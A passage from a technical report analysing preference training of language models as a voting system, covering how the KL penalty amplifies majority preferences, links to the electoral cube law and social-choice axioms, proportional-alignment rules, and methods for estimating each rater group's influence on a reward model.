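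The benefit of fixing the data also depends on β. At β = 1, the repair removes all 17 points of disproportionality, but at β = 0.1 it only lowers the index from 40.0 to 38.3. At least for prompts like this one, a company that trains with a small β is spending money on the wrong stage if it recruits a perfectly balanced pool.

Small errors in the data matter most when opinion is almost evenly divided. Near an even split, each extra point of data share adds about 1/β points of outcome share, so at β = 0.1 a side with a 51% data share gets 60% of the answers. A small group also has the most voting power, or chance of changing the result, when opinion is closely divided.

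Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the same policy formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that if the starting model gives the answers equal probability, the trained model matches the reward model's preferences when β is 1, and smaller values of β amplify the preference for the more popular answer. At β = 0.1, an answer that 70% of people prefer gets more than 99% of the probability.

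An analyst can't calculate the exponent from the published β alone. The formula assumes that the reward model has learned the true score differences, but real reward models often overfit their comparisons. If a reward model stretches every difference by a factor $c$, the exponent becomes $c/\beta$, so a β of 2 gives the right exponent, 1, when the reward model doubles the differences. The analyst would also have to check the reward model's predictions against how people actually split.

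### The cube law of elections

Political scientists have long known a formula of the same form. The cube law, first proposed around 1910 for two-party elections in single-seat districts, holds that the ratio of the parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes. A party with 60% of the votes gets about 77% of the seats, which is the model's outcome at β = 1/3. King and Browning, in *Democratic Representation and Partisan Bias in Congressional Elections*, generalize the law by letting the exponent vary and adding a factor for bias. With $v$ for a party's share of the votes and $s$ for its share of the seats,

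$$\frac{s}{1-s} = b\left(\frac{v}{1-v}\right)^{\rho}.$$

This matches the policy formula term by term, with the exponent ρ corresponding to 1/β and the bias $b$ to the starting model's odds. An exponent of 1 with no bias gives proportional representation, and an infinite exponent gives the larger party everything. The comparison with preference training is new in this report.

Real elections don't follow the cube exactly. Tufte (1973), in *The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two-Party Systems*, tested the law and two alternatives against 132 elections in six two-party systems. Taagepera (1986), in *Reformulating the Cube Law for Proportional Representation Elections*, reports that other exponents often fit better, such as 2.5 for Britain. For elections where the leading party in a district takes all of that district's seats, Taagepera predicts the exponent by dividing the logarithm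 of the number of voters by the logarithm of the number of districts. This gives about 2.6 for Britain, 2.9 for the US House of Representatives, 3.2 for New Zealand and 5 for the US Electoral College. A β of 0.1 corresponds to an exponent of 10, so training at that setting favours the majority far more than any of these systems.

In preference training, a prompt is the closest thing to an electoral district. Even if the majority on each prompt wins it outright, the side with more support overall may not win every prompt, because support varies between prompts. Suppose one style of answer has 45% support on three prompts in ten and about 66% on the others, for an average of 60%. With a very small β, the model would use that style on 70% of the prompts rather than 100%. A group loses on every prompt only if the same people are in the minority each time.

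King and Browning see no reason to call one exponent inherently fairer than another, as long as the system treats both parties alike. A high exponent helps a legislature form a majority that can govern, so they regard the choice as a political or judicial one. That defence is weaker for a chatbot, which doesn't need a majority to answer a question. Developers set β to guard against errors in the reward model, and may not notice that they are also choosing a system of representation.

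### A starting model with a favourite

King and Browning complain that earlier research confused bias with the exponent, and people could make the same mistake in training. Suppose the starting model gives A's answer only 20% of the time. With proportional data, A's outcome share is 27% at β = 1, 46% at β = 1/3 and 94% at β = 0.1. The Loosemore–Hanby index is about 33, 14 and 34, so the outcome is most proportional at β = 1/3.

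A β of about 0.23 would give A's answer 60%, because the amplification would cancel the bias. But if that answer had 70% support instead, the same β would give it 91%, so a developer can't correct a biased starting model with a single β for all prompts.

Xiao and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the starting model. Often one answer had almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. When the starting model gives an answer almost no probability, training with a KL penalty can't make that answer likely, however many raters prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

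Part of the effect probably comes from answer length. A model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one. The measurement also compares exact wordings, but a model can express the same view in thousands of ways. Outcome share depends on the total probability of all the answers a group would prefer, which could be much more balanced.

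Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. In theory, this removes the starting model from the formula and sets the exponent to 1. The pure version sometimes produced nonsense, including a single word repeated over and over, so they limited it to answers to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability. This version reduced the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's (0 would be a perfect match) from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

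### Three or more answers

Taagepera also gives a form of the law for many parties, in which a party's share of the seats is

$$s_i = \frac{v_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j v_j^{\,n}}.$$

Preference training also has this form if one Bradley–Terry model describes everybody, so that people differ only by chance. The fraction of people who like an answer best is then proportional to $e^{r}$, and the exponent $n$ is 1/β. At β = 1/3, three answers that are the favourites of 60, 30 and 10% of people would make up 88.5, 11.1 and 0.4% of the output.

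A single Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit groups with different values, and this can produce much stranger results. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, X, Y and Z, and members of the same group rank them identically.

| Group | Share of population and data | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | X | Y | Z |
| B | 30% | Y | Z | X |
| C | 10% | Z | Y | X |

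Answer X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and Y beats Z by 90 to 10. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote, and it is also the first choice of 60% of people. Yet a reward model fitted to these comparisons gives Y the highest score.

To see why, write $P_{ij}$ for the fraction of raters who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the best fit satisfies

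$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}P_{ij}$$

for every answer. The left side adds up an answer's predicted chances of beating each rival, and the right side adds up the fractions of raters who actually preferred it. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have a larger total on the right. That total is the answer's Borda score, named after an old voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every rival ranked below it. Kim and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking is always the Borda ranking, a result they credit to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

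In the example, X scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, Y scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and Z scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Solving for the scores and applying the policy formula with a starting model that gives all three equal probability gives the following outcome shares.

| β | X (A's favourite) | Y (B's favourite) | Z (C's favourite) | Loosemore–Hanby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 20.2 |
| 1/3 | 38.6% | 59.7% | 1.8% | 29.7 |
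| 0.1 | 18.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% | 51.1 |

A group with 30% of the population and 30% of the data now gets its favourite answer 81% of the time at β = 0.1. Even β = 1, which gave exactly proportional outcomes with two answers, no longer does. This outcome is defensible because Y is everyone's first or second choice and may be a reasonable compromise. But it follows from the loss function and which answers the raters saw, not from a decision by the developer to compromise.

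Without Z, the raters would have compared only X and Y, and X would have received 98% of the output at β = 0.1. Adding Z, which only a tenth of people like best, moves most of the output from A's favourite to B's, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. The candidate answers that the language model writes therefore affect which group's favourite receives most of the output.

The result also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they rarely compared Z with anything, comparisons between X and Y would dominate the fit, and X would come out ahead again. The problem arises most directly when raters rank several answers to one prompt, as InstructGPT's raters did. It can also arise with two answers per prompt, when a reward model applies what it learned from one prompt to another.

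### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the Borda ranking by treating training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and a policy's payoff is the chance that a rater prefers its answer to the other policy's. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. According to Kim and colleagues, this gives the same result as a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns each answer a probability and draws one accordingly.

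If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it all the probability. In the example, Nash learning would therefore always produce X, giving a Loosemore–Hanby index of 40. The majority gets its preferred response, but B and C get nothing.

The lottery mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers X, Y, Z, another 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 30 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 20. In a three-answer cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so X gets 50%, Y 20% and Z 30%. The second-largest group's first choice, Y, gets the smallest share. Nash learning is a sensible way to resolve a cycle of pairwise contests, but its probabilities depend on winning margins rather than on how many people rank each answer first.

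### Failed axioms, and a defence of RLHF

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, tests voting rules against conditions called axioms. *Condorcet consistency* requires a rule to put the Condorcet winner first. *Pairwise majority consistency* is stricter and applies to whole rankings. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule must return that ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting fails both conditions in the three-answer example.

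*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) presents a more damaging result for linear reward functions, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness. Fitting such a function can violate Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must rank higher. It can also violate pairwise majority consistency, and both violations can occur with many other loss functions. A linear function can't raise one answer's score without also changing the scores of answers with similar features, so a function that fits the data well overall can still contradict a unanimous preference.

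It is less clear how often this happens in large reward models. Their final layer is usually linear, but training also changes the features it receives, so they are far more flexible than models with a fixed list of features. Micha describes a different rule that satisfies both axioms. It is a version of the Copeland method, which ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats by majority vote.

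Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic conditions. They point out that developers usually pay only one rater to judge each pair of answers, so every recorded preference is 100 to 0 and the answer with the highest Borda score is the one with the most wins. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if exactly one rater judges each pair.

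The proof applies to the recorded comparisons, where the "majority" on each pair is a single rater. In the three-answer example, suppose a separate randomly chosen rater judges each pair. The chance that X wins both its contests is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the chance that Y wins both is 0.4 × 0.9, also 36%. So Y is as likely as X to be the Condorcet winner in the training data, even though 60% of the population prefers X to Y. The theorem gives a mathematical reason why RLHF often matches the preferences in its training data, but it doesn't show that RLHF follows the majority of the population.

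Using one rater per prompt can even make the model more proportional. If a single randomly chosen rater ranks all three answers for each prompt, the top answer is X on 60% of prompts, Y on 30% and Z on 10%. A reward model fitted to each prompt separately would reproduce these shares on average, even with a tiny β. Real reward models generalize across prompts, which makes them useful but also moves them back towards the pooled preferences.

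When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This makes the fit follow the Copeland method and satisfies the majority axioms for the whole group of raters. But like other majority votes on labels, it reduces the minority's influence.

They also propose a more demanding axiom, *group preference matching*. It divides people into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley–Terry model, and requires the trained model's output distribution to be the average of the groups' preferred distributions, weighted by group size. RLHF fails this axiom. They suggest approximating the target by the share of raters who rank each answer first, then reweighting the loss to reproduce those shares. This would need many more raters and comparisons than developers usually use.

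### A minimum share for every group

Kim and colleagues start from the same idea of first choices. They put everyone with the same favourite answer in one group, so a group here is defined by an opinion about a prompt and not by age or nationality. Write $w_k$ for the fraction of people whose favourite is answer $k$. A training rule satisfies their condition, *population-proportional alignment*, if

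$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \ge \alpha \quad \text{for every group,}$$

with α above zero. The left side is an advantage ratio, so the best α a policy achieves is its smallest ratio. At α = 1 every group gets exactly its share, and at α = 0.5 no group gets less than half. Neither unpenalized RLHF nor Nash learning guarantees any α above zero, because both can give one answer all the probability.

A voting rule called random dictatorship achieves α = 1 by picking a voter at random and adopting that voter's favourite. But a developer can't apply this rule with only pooled comparisons, because they don't show how many people have each favourite. Kim and colleagues demonstrate this with two populations.

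| Ranking | Fraction of first population | Fraction of second population |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Y, X, Z | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, X, Y | 1/3 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer X to Z, and two-thirds prefer Y to Z. Any method that uses only these percentages must produce the same model for both. Yet a third of the first population likes Y best, while nobody in the second does.

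The developer loses this information by pooling the comparisons. If each rater ranks all the candidate answers to a prompt, and the data record which rater made each comparison, the developer can count first choices directly. Some projects already collect such rankings, so keeping them may be easier than compensating for their loss.

Pooled data limits what any method can guarantee. Suppose a prompt has $M$ possible answers and every comparison is split 50 to 50. A cautious method can do no better than give each answer a probability of $1/M$. But half the population might rank one answer first while the other half ranks it last, with the remaining answers evenly matched. The half that ranks it first then gets $1/M$ of the output, so its advantage ratio is $2/M$. No method can therefore guarantee an α above $2/M$ for every possible population, which is 0.2 with ten answers and 0.02 with a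 hundred.

This is a worst case, and most real comparisons are more informative. Everyone whose favourite is answer $i$ prefers it to each alternative, so $w_i$ can't exceed the smallest fraction of raters who prefer $i$ to any one rival. Kim and colleagues call this upper limit $u_i$ and set each answer's probability in proportion to it:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The resulting α is at least $1/\sum_j u_j$, which a developer can calculate from the comparisons alone. In the example with groups A, B and C, the upper limits are 0.6 for X, 0.4 for Y and 0.1 for Z. The rule gives them 54.5%, 36.4% and 9.1% of the output. Its α is 0.91 and its Loosemore–Hanby index is 6.4, compared with at least 20 for RLHF at the settings in the earlier table and 40 for Nash learning. With only two answers, the upper limits equal the true shares, so the rule is exactly proportional.

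The rule also limits how much a group can gain by lying. Kim and colleagues describe an election under the Borda rule in which 30% of voters rank the answers X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X wins. If the 45% pretend to prefer Z to X, Y wins and gets all the output. Under Kim and colleagues' own rule, a group with a fraction $w$ of the population cannot raise its favourite's share of the output above $(1+w)/2$. In this example, the group couldn't raise Y's share above 45%.

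A guarantee for minorities inevitably conflicts with Condorcet consistency. When 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Condorcet consistency requires the model to give it every time, whereas any positive α requires it to give the other answer sometimes. Kim and colleagues therefore offer an adjustable version of the rule:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i\,e^{\beta_K u_i}}{\sum_j u_j\,e^{\beta_K u_j}}.$$

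They call the new parameter β, but it isn't the KL strength, so it is written as $\beta_K$ here. The two work in opposite directions, since raising $\beta_K$ favours the majority, whereas raising the KL strength keeps the model closer to its starting version. At $\beta_K = 0$ the formula reduces to the original rule, and as $\beta_K$ grows it approaches a rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists.

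### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They sampled 100,000 comparisons, trained each method on them and repeated the experiment 50 times. A method's win rate is the chance that a person prefers its recommendation to a film chosen at random.

| Method | Win rate | α |
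|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Kim and colleagues' rule, $\beta_K = 0$ | 0.599 | 0.487 |

Every group of people with the same favourite film therefore got at least 49% of its proportional share under the new rule. This was considerably better than the guarantee of about 26% implied by the average upper limit on a film's share, which was 0.189. As $\beta_K$ increased, the win rate rose to RLHF's level and α fell to zero. The average gain from misreporting was 6.1 percentage points for RLHF, 1.2 for Nash learning, and below 0.1 for the new rule with $\beta_K = 1$.

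The drop in win rate looks large partly because this measure favours RLHF by design. An answer's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative is essentially its Borda score, and RLHF without a KL penalty always picks the answer with the highest Borda score, so no other method can achieve a higher win rate. A proportional method has to recommend some films that most people like less, and each of those recommendations counts as a loss even when it is exactly what a minority wanted.

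The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and compared their rule with DPO in three tests. In the first, the model chose among ten colours, with 1,000 simulated raters. The other two, on expertise and style, used prompts from a public set of 52,000 instructions. GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two invented groups making up 80% and 20% of the population, and later classified the trained model's answers. In the expertise test, one group preferred answers for schoolchildren and the other preferred answers for PhD students. In the style test, one preferred friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones. Win rates are measured against the model before fine-tuning.

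| Test | Measure | Rule with $\beta_K = 0$ | Rule with $\beta_K = 1$ | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| | α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| | α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| | α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The rule with $\beta_K = 0$ had the highest α in all three tests, but the values are low. In theory, the rule should reach an α of 1 when there are two kinds of answer. Choosing at random would have given a higher α in every test. A model that picked one of ten colours at random would have an α of at least 0.1, and one that gave each of two kinds of answer half the time would score 0.625 with an 80 to 20 split. So a high α alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything about its raters, which is a reason to report it with the win rate or another measure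 of quality.

The colour test also doesn't match the formula, under which raising $\beta_K$ from 0 to 1 can reduce α by a factor of at most 2.7. In the test, α fell by a factor of about 300. Something in the training must account for most of that drop, so the test is poor evidence that $\beta_K$ controls the balance in a language model. In the style results, which use an 80 to 20 split, the paper's definition seems to limit the win rate to 0.80, but all the reported values are higher.

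The DPO results provide a check on the odds formula from the start of the section. Kim and colleagues set the ordinary KL strength to 0.01 in the expertise and style tests, which implies an exponent of 100 and almost no answers for the minority. If the minority was the group that fell short, as the high win rates suggest, it still got about 3% of the answers in the expertise test and 8% in the style test, compared with a proportional share of 20%. The model made only one pass through the data and probably stopped well short of the optimum. The formula gives the point towards which training moves the model, so an actual run may leave a minority with more than the formula predicts but still far less than its share.

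## Estimating how much a group moved the model

A group's outcome share shows how often it gets the answers it wants, but not how much its comparisons changed the model.

### Success and decisiveness

Researchers who study voting power have terms for this difference. In *Success Versus Decisiveness*, Laruelle, Valenciano and Martinez (2006) call a voter successful if the result is the one they voted for, and decisive if their vote was also crucial to it. They generalize an equation from the political philosopher Brian Barry:

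$$\text{success} = \text{decisiveness} + \text{luck}.$$

Luck here is the chance that a voter gets the result they voted for without their vote being crucial to it. It has been suggested that "irrelevance" might be a better word.

Suppose each prompt has two possible answers, all members of a group prefer the same one, and the model always gives the answer preferred by groups with more than half of the training weight. For the table, we also assume that each group is equally likely to prefer either answer, independently of the other groups.

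| Data shares of A, B and C | Chance of success | Chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 100%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 45, 40, 15 | 75%, 75%, 75% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

If group A has 60% of the weight, it decides every outcome, and B and C get their way half the time only because they happen to agree with A. If the weights are 45%, 40% and 15%, any two groups can outvote the third, so the smallest group has as much power as the largest.

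The chances of being decisive in the table are the groups' Banzhaf indices. Another common measure of power, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on adding the groups' weights one at a time, in every possible order. A group's index is the share of orders in which its weight first creates a majority. With weights of 45, 40 and 15, the second group added always creates the majority, and each group is second in a third of the orders. With weights of 60, 30 and 10, A always creates the majority.

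In the table, a group's chance of success is always halfway between its chance of being decisive and 100%, so some researchers have treated the two as one idea on different scales. An earlier version of the paper, *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), proves that this relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. Rater groups share many preferences, so the relation usually won't hold for them. In the 60, 30, 10 case, if C agrees with A on 90% of prompts, C's chance of success rises to 90% but its chance of being decisive stays at zero.

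Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that measuring either success or decisiveness requires both the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. In preference training, the counterparts are the training method and each group's preferences on each prompt.

Strictly speaking, outcome share measures satisfaction rather than success, because a group with no raters can still get the outcome it wants. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, use "success" only for people who attempted something and "satisfaction" for anyone whose wish comes true. Their example of satisfaction without success, which they credit to Matthew Braham, is a person who wants to be rich and is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in their lap.

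### When power indices apply to training

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are a reasonable guide when each group has a single preference on each prompt and training is close to winner-take-all. A very small β makes training close to winner-take-all unless opinion is almost evenly divided. Under those conditions, correcting the company's data from 77, 20 and 3% to 60, 30 and 10% leaves B and C with no power, because A still has a majority by itself.

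At β = 1 the indices are wrong for two-answer prompts. Training then averages preferences instead of picking a winner, so each comparison shifts the outcome whether or not its side has a majority. Suppose groups A, B and C supply 60, 30 and 10% of the data, and A prefers the first answer while B and C prefer the second. The model gives the first answer 60% of the time. Without C's comparisons, A would supply 60 of the remaining 90 points, and the model would give the first answer 66.7% of the time. C therefore moves the model by 6.7 points, although its power is zero on both indices.

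Real reward models also generalize from one prompt to another, whereas the indices treat every prompt as a separate election. I expect the indices to be most useful as a warning that a group's weight may give it no influence, and much less useful for estimating how much influence it has.

### What reward models favour

Most published measurements by group concern success, or satisfaction, rather than decisiveness. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on survey questions without a correct answer. The main set, OpinionQA, has 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and covers 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle converted the reward model's scores for the answer options into percentages and compared these with the percentage of each group that chose each option. The resulting alignment score runs from 0, when the two distributions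 are as far apart as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

Elle also ran the test on PRISM, where alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. But the ranking of groups by alignment was largely similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The correlation was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The reward models best matched Southerners with less formal education.

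This consistency could arise simply because the reward models give every option nearly the same score, which makes their percentages almost equal. On a question with two options, such a model would have an alignment of about 1 with an evenly split group and about 0.5 with a unanimous one. Groups with divided opinions would therefore look well represented by any such model. Groups with more extreme political views did rank poorly in Elle's results, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

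The study of African American Language by Mire and colleagues measures something slightly different, which is how much accuracy reward models lose when texts are translated into that dialect. In its main test, on 1,843 prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, the 17 models lost an average of 4 percentage points, with individual losses ranging from 1 to 7. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher if the texts were in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN higher if they were in translated African American Language. When the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a mainstream English reply higher than one in the same dialect as the prompt.

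On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they are a poor match for what reward models normally score. The accuracy test took its "better" answers partly from human judges and partly from pairing a strong model with a weak one, not specifically from speakers of the dialect. The test shows that the models serve the dialect worse, which matters in itself, but it doesn't measure the speakers' outcome share.

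### Why the raters may not be the cause

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and thought this could plausibly explain part of the loss of accuracy. But reward models are built from language models and may also inherit preferences from them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is "the greatest thing ever", the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

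To check the cause, they trained their own pairs of reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, and compared the scores for words about individual achievement with those for words about relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for about the first third of training and then persisted. Mostly removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, although that team's method deliberately preserved more of the starting model.

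The rater pool was the same for each pair, so it can't explain these gaps. A group that values relationships above achievement might do well with one reward model and badly with another, even if its share of the data stayed the same. The experiments covered short answers and a few kinds of values, and it's unclear how large the effect would be in ordinary conversations. But they show that an outcome gap can't be treated as evidence about who the raters were.

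Testing the same kind of model before and after it learns from a dataset gives better evidence of the dataset's effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested two releases of an open reward model on the 160,800 comparisons in its version of HH. The developer had trained the earlier release on other data and the later one on HH as well.

| Did the reward model favour the rater's choice? | Share of comparisons |
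|---|---|
| Before and after | 48% |
| Only after | 26% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% |
| Only before | 8% |

The later release agreed with the raters on 74% of comparisons, and the earlier one on 57%. Both agreed with the raters on 48%, which in Barry's terms looks mostly like luck. Only the later release agreed on 26%, which looks mostly like decisiveness. On another 8%, only the earlier release agreed. These labels are approximate because the two releases may also differ by chance, and the test reused comparisons from the later model's training.

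Nobody can break the HH table down by demographic group, since Anthropic's survey of its raters was anonymous. A researcher could do it with PRISM or Community Alignment. Even then, a group's comparisons could move into the "only after" row because another group's data changed the model. To separate the groups' effects, a researcher has to change what each group contributes.

### Retraining without a group

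The direct method compares models trained with and without a group's comparisons. If $f$ is something measurable, such as how often the model gives a certain answer, and $D_g$ is the part of the data $D$ from group $g$, the group's effect is

$$\Delta_g = f(D) - f(D \setminus D_g).$$

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that retraining a model once for each left-out training example is typically infeasible. Three groups require only four training runs, one on all the data and one with each group left out. This is manageable for a reward model, but retraining the main model as well would take far more compute.

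In the example with proportional data and β = 1, removing C raises the first answer from 60% to 66.7%, so C's effect on that answer is −6.7 points. Removing B raises it to 85.7%, an effect of −25.7 points. Removing A leaves only raters who prefer the second answer, so in theory the first falls to 0%, and A's effect is +60 points.

Removing A also takes away most of the data, so a real model might get worse for reasons unrelated to A's preferences. A useful control is to retrain a second model after removing the same number of comparisons at random from the whole pool. The difference between the two retrained models is due to whose comparisons are missing rather than how many.

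This method can miss influence that several groups share. Suppose training is winner-take-all, three groups have weights of 45, 40 and 15, and everyone prefers the same answer. Removing any one group changes nothing, so each group's measured effect is zero, although together they determined the result.

Random variation between training runs is a more practical problem. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, trained an image classifier and estimated how much individual photographs contributed to its accuracy. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training data. For 20 photographs, the average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001, so a photograph's rank in one run was almost useless for predicting its rank in another.

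A group's effect should be much steadier than one photograph's, since thousands of comparisons move a model more. This applies less to C, which supplied only 300 comparisons to the company's original dataset. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) also points out that data can change the spread of results across runs without changing the average. A company that ships one model may care about this, because users get the result of a single run.

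### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing data without retraining. At the end of training, the pulls of all the comparisons on the model's parameters balance. If one comparison had slightly less weight, the parameters would settle at a new balance nearby. One can calculate the direction and speed of that movement, then extrapolate to removing the comparison completely. For a group, the estimated effect on $f$ is

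$$I_g = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in g} \nabla \ell_i .$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on comparison $i$, the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the total loss, which describes how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from its minimum. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts the change in parameters into a change in $f$, the quantity being measured.

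For a Bradley–Terry reward model, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\big(1-\sigma(r^+-r^-)\big)\,\nabla(r^+-r^-),$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The factor in front is the reason why comparisons that contradict the current scores pull harder than those that confirm them. A group that mostly agrees with the trained model therefore tends to have little influence per comparison, even if its success is high.

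The estimate works best for small changes, and removing a whole group can be a large one. The example shows what goes wrong.

| Group | Effect on the first answer, by retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | +60.0 points | +24.0 points |
| B | −25.7 points | −18.0 points |
| C | −6.7 points | −6.0 points |

The estimate is good for C and far too small for A. Removing comparisons from one side increases the influence of each one left, but the estimate uses the influence each had at the start.

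Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same pattern in real data. In each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25 to 25% of the data and retrained simple classifiers without each group. The estimated and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, so accurate rankings aren't guaranteed.

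Koh and colleagues left open whether this pattern extends to neural networks. The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. Neural network losses don't, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions without that assumption. Randomness is a problem here too, as *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

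Koh and colleagues also used influence functions to estimate how each person who wrote examples for MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs, affected a classifier's performance. The number of examples a person had written didn't predict their influence. The most prolific person wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the total, and retraining without them confirmed the estimate that they had made the classifier worse. The classifier was basic and got only about half of its answers right, so the details may not carry over to language models. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a person's share of the data as a substitute for their causal influence.

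### Influence functions for reward models

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. The main obstacle is the size of the matrix $H$, which would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries even though they trained only 42 million parameters. They used an existing approximation that replaces the inverse of $H$ with an average of many simple inverses, one per comparison. They also compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the approximation without compression.

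They tested whether influence scores could be used to find biased labels. They switched 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 comparisons from HH to favour longer answers. In another experiment, they switched 4.17% to favour flattering or overly agreeable ones. They then calculated each comparison's influence on the reward model's errors on a validation set of separate comparisons that reflected the judgements they wanted. A randomly chosen switched label had a more harmful score than a randomly chosen unswitched one about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The figure for the other scoring methods was about 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

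Human reviewers also checked the method's results on the original HH labels. They judged that 47 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The approximation is therefore good enough to be useful, although nobody can compare it with exact influence scores for a model of this size.

These scores are for single labels. An analyst could add them up by group, but the result would depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues replaced their validation set with one from another dataset, the 80% figure for length fell to 62%. A validation set that reflects the majority's taste would also make a sincere minority preference look like an error. To measure group influence, it would be better to build a separate validation set from each group's preferences and report every group's influence on each set.

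### Shapley values over groups

Shapley values deal with the overlap between groups that retraining without one group can miss. They come from the same idea as the Shapley–Shubik index. One adds the groups' data in every possible order, records how much each group changes the model when it arrives, and averages. For $k$ groups,

$$\phi_g=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[f(S\cup g)-f(S)\big],$$

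where the sum covers every set $S$ of other groups, including the empty one. In the example, the starting model gives the first answer 50% of the time, and training on each combination gives the following results.

| Data used | First answer |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A only | 100% |
| B only, C only, or B and C | 0% |
| A and B | 66.7% |
| A and C | 85.7% |
| All three | 60% |

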